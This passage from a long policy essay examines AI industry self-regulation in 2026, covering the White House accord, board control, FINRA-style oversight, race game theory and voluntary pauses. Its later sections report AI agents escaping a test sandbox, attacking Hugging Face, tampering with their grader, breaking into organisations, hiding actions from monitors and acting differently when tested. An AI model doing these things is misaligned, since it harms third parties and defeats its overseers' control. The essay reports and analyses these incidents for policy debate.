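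The accord's wording is loose even for a voluntary commitment. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States examines that wording. By law, companies' agreements with the committee must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach. The official finds a firm "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. That reading is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this", but they did not define the terms an outsider would need to check compliance. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is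 not enough*, likewise objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

The accord may also change little at companies that were already doing most of what it describes. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised before signing to use independent evaluators. The signatories did not promise to slow development, although Amodei and Altman had both called for that two weeks earlier. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

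The accord does have some value to people who favour leaving restraint to companies. Six competitors agreed on a list of safeguards at a single lunch, and within about two months they had dates for most of them. The accord also shifted the government's position, since Sacks had previously dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". And it gave official approval to safety meetings between rivals, which the companies had feared might break antitrust law's ban on collusion. Austin calls this a "soft antitrust waiver". But companies can't rely on it, because the morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended, revealed that his agency was investigating several signatories.

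The White House text also allows for legislation to replace self-policing, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### Checks on a chief executive inside the company

The accord's fourth layer relies on independent board committees, so it is only as strong as the boards. Defenders of company restraint can point to three companies whose owners or founders have changed the usual system of shareholder control.

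Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who neglect that duty, so a bystander harmed by a model cannot enforce it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, is meant to be a stronger check. Its trustees choose their own successors, and they gained their voting power in stages. A majority of trustees could in principle replace Amodei for taking too much risk, even if investors supported him.

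One weakness of the trust, as Anthropic described it in 2023, is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders have more reason to do so as the money at stake grows, and Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, when the foundation took a stake of about 26 per cent. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and on safety questions the business's directors must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business at the time of the change, so they were largely supervising themselves.

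At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg holds special shares that carry ten votes each, which give him about 60 per cent of the votes although he owns around an eighth of the company. This could help a founder who wanted to give up profit for safety, since angry investors could not dismiss him. But it also means that Zuckerberg can vote out the members of an "independent" board committee.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

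On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, so no investor could overrule them. The four included Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the sale had collapsed. Within five days, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner and McCauley left.

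In a May 2024 essay for *The Economist*, the two former directors wrote that they had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure would let the company govern itself. They had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must build effective regulation. They said Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of internal safety procedures. But they warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones.

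Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to Altman's dismissal. They also wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of close contact. But they agreed with the former directors that government regulation is essential in a democracy.

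If WilmerHale was right, the episode tested whether a board can remove a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor want to keep, not whether it can block an unsafe model. This board failed to remove its chief executive. The directors weakened their position by barely explaining themselves to employees, and a better-prepared board might have held out. The case is strong evidence that legal control of a company is not enough when the company's value lies in people who can leave together, though one case can't prove that self-governance always fails. Staff pressure, which is supposed to make companies careful, worked here against directors who were trying to hold their chief executive to account.

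Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they dismissed Amodei, because his staff could leave too. OpenAI's safety committee may find it easier to use its power to stop a release, since employees can accept a delay to one model without choosing between the board and their chief executive.

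## The case for self-regulation under a public regulator

OpenAI's board could not uphold its decision to dismiss Altman, which is a reason to want someone outside the company who can overrule its leaders. But outsiders usually know less about a model than the people who built it. Supervised self-regulation tries to deal with both problems. An industry body uses its members' expertise to write detailed rules and checks that members follow them. A public agency can approve, overrule or replace those rules, and it has the power to compel companies to comply.

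This arrangement fits Christiano's division between aims and means, so its supporters can accept both the democratic argument and the argument from expertise. For AI, most of them have the same American model in mind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

### How American brokers regulate themselves

In 1938, Congress let brokers form self-regulatory associations under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets. FINRA, the present association, is a private nonprofit funded by its members. It enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

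Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA, so a broker who rejects its rules has to leave the business. The United States had 3,184 registered brokerage firms in 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

FINRA drafts its own rules, but most take effect only with the SEC's approval. Govinfo's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the statutory timetable. The SEC publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings. Those proceedings can run until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, which a federal judge called "plenary power", according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

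When FINRA's staff accuse a firm of breaking a rule, a panel of three hears the case. A FINRA employee chairs it and the other two members come from the industry, according to *Adjudications & Decisions*. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. FINRA expelled four firms and barred 182 people in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. In 2025 it ordered $154 million in fines, repayments to customers and surrendered profits, according to a law firm's count reported in ThinkAdvisor.

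A firm that loses can appeal to a FINRA committee, which may reduce or increase the penalty. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, according to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council*, and after that to a federal court.

Alpine Securities tested this sequence after a FINRA panel expelled the firm and ordered it to stop charging unfair prices. Alpine's appeal suspended the expulsion but not the pricing order, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon (2024). Alpine also sued, arguing that a private body may not exercise this much government power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for a review had run out. WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* explains that expulsion without that review probably breaks the constitutional limit on giving public power to private bodies.

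The ruling suggests that an American AI industry body would need a public agency above it before it could shut anyone out of a market. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise sees self-regulators as only one part of AI regulation. Even under SEC oversight, FINRA has critics. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

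### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that the United States should set it up under federal oversight and that the industry should provide most of the money.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier-class". The developer would hand over such a model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets round its safeguards. The body would design the tests with developers at first, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

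Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

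The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) instead prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

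The best argument for Hassabis's version over Amodei's is that an industry-funded body could pay the salaries that good researchers command, while the federal testing centre has little money. But industry funding creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such a body with the credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in 2008 after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It recommends that developers pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of standards.

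Testing a model is also harder than checking a broker's prices. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled, and that a model can change after it passes. The body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it a target for foreign spies.

Enforcing the rules against foreign developers is another gap. Hassabis wants them to cover every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit their models for testing. Once the tests were compulsory, the United States could ban the sale of untested models, but a ban would do little to restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

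### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan lost its government role in about ten weeks. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

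OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead "without government oversight".

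A Chinese-language summary of that report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. They planned to give the Authority four tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
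- spelling out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the federal testing centre had too few resources for the job, but testing by both could duplicate work. 李 also reports that the group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of freely available models, though they would come under the standards if their models became capable enough.

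The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 4 December, there had been no news of a launch. Reuters reported that the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, so they may have to choose auditors before the Authority has accredited any.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
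|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None |
| Who must take part | Almost every broker | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Membership undecided |
| Control of the rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | The body writes the tests; federal agencies help with national security | The body writes them |
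| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Mostly independent | Undecided |
| Funding | Member firms | Mostly the industry | None announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are compulsory | None announced |
| Appeal | Internal committee, then the SEC, then the courts | None described | None announced |

Even a close copy of FINRA would have trouble disciplining AI developers. FINRA can expel one broker out of more than 3,000 without much effect on its budget or on the market. An AI body with half a dozen members would depend on each of them for money and models. Fines on FINRA's scale would not deter them, since everything it ordered brokers to pay in 2025 comes to about a tenth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. The power to keep a model off the market would matter far more, but the Authority could not legally get that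 power without the government.

### Licensed private regulators

A government can also use private expertise without putting one industry body in charge. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license several private regulators and require AI companies to hire one of them. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate. The private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective ways to meet those targets, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet them.

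Companies might hire the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check regulators' results, which should work for common harms such as fraud. It would work badly for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one could both go for years without an accident.

California has put part of this idea into law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety and risks of AI models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state will designate and oversee these organisations. AB 1405, a companion law, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

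A register does not require developers to hire anyone on it, but a state can offer incentives for verification. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence, however, would weaken one of the few financial reasons a company has to avoid harming bystanders. In November 2026 a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom, which included Hadfield, recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals would bring California much closer to supervised self-regulation than the two laws do on their own.

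### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. After the Act became law, the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes in detail how to meet these duties. A company may sign the code and follow it to show that it complies. A company that refuses, as Meta did, has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

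Independent experts drafted the code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies, so the industry had less control than brokers have over FINRA's rules. The Act as passed in 2024 also lets the Commission write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate. This arrangement is the most complete version of the middle position now in force for AI. A company that refuses to sign gains only the freedom to choose its own method of complying with the Act, whereas an American company that stays out of the Standards Authority would escape its rules altogether.

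### Whether a voluntary body forestalls a law

Voluntary rules can make a statute less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how this happens. In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. The people they affect then decide whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a compulsory standard.

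Companies can work out in advance how much voluntary restraint would make it not worthwhile for the public to campaign for a law. In a simplified version, let *L* be the value of the law to the public, *c* the cost of campaigning for it and *V* the value of the restraint. The public won't campaign if *V* is at least *L* − *c*. If the law would be worth 100 and the campaign would cost 30, companies need only offer restraint worth 70. They can offer less when a campaign is harder to organise, because *c* is higher.

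This bargain may be reasonable, since with these numbers the public ends up with 70 either way and companies avoid stricter rules. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that American companies cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies restrain themselves in response to a credible threat of law.

The bargain is worse if the public cannot see how much restraint it is getting. Outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but they struggle to tell whether an AI developer's internal controls work. Companies can also withdraw voluntary restraint after the campaign ends, and restarting it would cost another 30.

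Events in 2026 fit the theory only partly. The White House told the companies to agree on standards before it took further action. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. But Congress had not passed such a law before the companies made their plans either, so its inaction is weak evidence that the plans held it back.

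Some of these companies are also asking for legal requirements, which firms trying to avoid a law would not normally do. On 30 November Amodei called for mandatory audits and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. But a company may also ask for a weak law to prevent a stronger one. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked bill, which Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers, that would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Critics thought the bill's test for blocking a dangerous model was too hard to meet. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

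Defenders of a voluntary start reply that it gives testers time to find out which tests work before the law requires them. Membership in brokers' associations was also voluntary at first, but Congress did not make it compulsory until 1983, 45 years after it first allowed the associations. Brokers who stayed out in the meantime still had to obey federal securities law. Hassabis writes that compulsion "could quickly follow", without saying who would decide that the tests were ready. A statute that set a date for compulsory testing, rather than a promise to consider one later, would answer most of this objection.

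### Whether the rules would shut out rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that companies could appear to be "moat digging" if they seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). David Sacks similarly complained that Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot.

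Executives at small brokers have likewise complained privately for years that FINRA singles out firms without the resources to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). These complaints come from the firms under investigation, and small firms might break more rules.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. That answers most of Sacks's complaint, since a company able to train a frontier model can probably handle a 30-day review. But smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. The benchmarks that set the threshold also determine which competitors have to wait for approval, so developers should not choose them.

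Securities law addresses this problem by barring FINRA from burdening competition more than the law's purposes require, and the SEC has to reject a proposed rule that does. This safeguard can be slow. The New York Stock Exchange, another self-regulator under the SEC, let its members charge fixed commissions until 1975, more than 40 years after Congress created the agency, but the SEC did eventually end the practice. If the Standards Authority opens without a public supervisor, a rival such as Cohere could still bring an antitrust case but would have no agency to ask for a change in the rules.

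## Whether companies' restraint survives competition

The Standards Authority would have no public supervisor, so it would work only if its members followed the rules even when breaking them was more profitable. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when companies would follow the rules.

### Two ways to describe a race

Suppose companies A and B each have a risky model and must decide whether to hold it back or race to release it. The table gives invented scores for how well each outcome suits each company, with A's score first.

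| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

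Trust does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still prefer the 4 points from racing to the 3 from holding back. A penalty can solve it. If a company loses 2 points for racing, racing alone gives it 2 and racing together gives it −1, so holding back is better whatever the other company does. Any penalty above 1 point would work if it were certain. If a regulator caught only half of the companies that raced, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

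Now suppose that both companies do best when neither races, perhaps because their leaders fear an accident.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since 4 beats 3. But if B races, A still does better by racing, which makes this an assurance game. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so holding back is better if *q* is above one half. A will therefore hold back without the threat of punishment if it has good reason to think that B probably will too. An inspector with access to both companies might provide that reason.

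The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to be sure that the others will hold back. Six companies signed the White House Accord. If one company racing ahead could lead all the others to abandon restraint, each signatory would have to rely on the other five. If each of those five were 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33 per cent.

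Companies also compete repeatedly, which can sustain restraint without a penalty even in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that breaks a truce gains 1 point in the first year, but it loses 2 points in every later year if its rival responds by racing from then on. The threat of this response can deter a breach if the rival would be able to see it and the company cares enough about later years. The threat fails if the company expects one round to settle the whole contest, as it might if it thought its next model could build all the later ones.

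### Which description fits AI

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Those are the preferences of a company in an assurance game. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others, which describes a race to the bottom on safety in terms closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each developer believes it gains by defecting.

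Past behaviour does not show which description is right. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow, but both games can end with everyone racing.

Anthropic's statement is weak evidence too, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains most when its rivals stop, which gives it a reason to sound willing to stop itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an even more generous promise from OpenAI's Charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the wording is loose enough that OpenAI could decide no rival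 qualifies.

Investors can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the market share a company won by racing alone were worth 2 more points to its shareholders, racing alone would be worth 5 points, more than the 4 from mutual restraint. Companies do face this pressure. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to dominate the market before selling shares to the public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has been telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

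Antitrust law can have the same effect by making an agreement expensive. If lawsuits over a joint pause reduced each company's payoff by 2 points, mutual restraint would be worth only 2 points, and racing alone would again be more attractive.

A penalty works less well when a rival is in another country. Suppose that B is a Chinese company and an American regulator can punish only A. In the prisoner's dilemma, B still races, while A now gets 0 by holding back and −1 by racing. The penalty stops A, which gives B its best result. This is the serious version of the argument that an American slowdown would help China, but it assumes that B is close enough behind to take A's place. The scores also leave out bystanders, who may be safer with one company racing than with two.

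### The promises to the White House

Companies' past promises offer a better test of their restraint than their stated preferences. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and publishing what the companies learned about safety.

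Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

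| Share of the 30 indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

(The paper prints 36.7 per cent for Adobe, but its own averages for groups of companies work only if Adobe scored 50.)

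The companies' average score was 53.3 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the promises suited their business better.

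Scores varied even more between promises. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that produce either one passed automatically. The eight with such models averaged 83.9 per cent. The average for all companies was 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight scoring zero, and 17 per cent on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero.

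All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only those two tested for every type of risk named in the commitments. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority. None of the companies met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

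A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have had good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Other scoring was generous. Meta got its point for child protection by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same without them. But more than a year after most companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

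### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As written, this is the strongest voluntary commitment that so many developers have made together.

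In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, ten of them among the original sixteen signatories. But publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise to keep and to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

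### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals did. Under the 2023 version, the company would pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The policy led Anthropic to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

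Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now instead publishes plans for future safeguards and reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It repeated the argument in June, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider public discussion.

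This reasoning is sound in both of the games above, where a company that holds back alone gets nothing. But an ordinary business that did not want to lose customers would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Either way, a commitment meant to hold under competition lasted less than two and a half years, and the company could rewrite it without anyone's permission. This is the clearest evidence so far that competition weakens voluntary commitments.

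### The pauses of 2026

Yet within months of that change, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work that they could legally have continued.

| What the company held back | Trigger | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | On hold until 28 August |
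| OpenAI: development and release of Astra | A finding on 6 August that it might have "critical" hacking ability | Released in September, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reached the internet in September | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Withdrawn from its planned October release |
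| Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skill, and hundreds of them attacked the Hugging Face platform. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

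According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped its most capable models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It next paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company reports "great cost and delays" to its research but doesn't quantify them. Its new monitoring also creates a continuing demand for computing power, roughly a fifth of what the monitored work uses.

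OpenAI slowed Astra's release under a rule written before the attack. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for a model that may have critical hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September the company was preparing to release Astra but would give only a handful of partners the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

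The September pause followed a smaller failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet before OpenAI contained it. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that none of these routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

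Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the July attack. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, they also reported weaknesses they had found in its internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

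Employees might notice a broken promise sooner, but reporting it is risky. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law".

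GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned public release after its own tests, before anyone outside the company had reported harm. But the public has only those tests to judge whether the decision was necessary or whether a later version is safe.

Anthropic paused some of its work after its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April. The company disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, of 31 August, reported that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended the riskier training environments.

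The public and even the victims often depend on the developer to find out what happened. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This was more disclosure than American federal law required, but each organisation had to wait for OpenAI to search its own records and decide to get in touch.

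### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, less than seven months after his company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. He argues for slowing down because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay does not derive this forecast from any measurement.

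Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. He now believes that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
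2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and deal with the difficulty of verifying them.

The evaluators would give companies the assurance they lack, because A could learn from B's evaluators whether B had stopped. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, which would be surprising if they all thought restraint was bad for business.

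Evaluators provide assurance only if rivals trust them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Neither fact proves bias, but a competitor might well prefer an evaluator that Anthropic does not pay.

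Recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so full access to a model's weights and training records may not reveal how it will act (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Verifying that a training run has stopped should be easier than verifying that a model is safe.

Karpf objects that Amodei is proposing to slow a race that his own company is winning. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead and its customers. This gives rivals a reason to suspect any limit that Anthropic helps to design. The proposal could still be sincere, and a leader that persuaded others to slow down might make everyone safer.

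### What antitrust law allows

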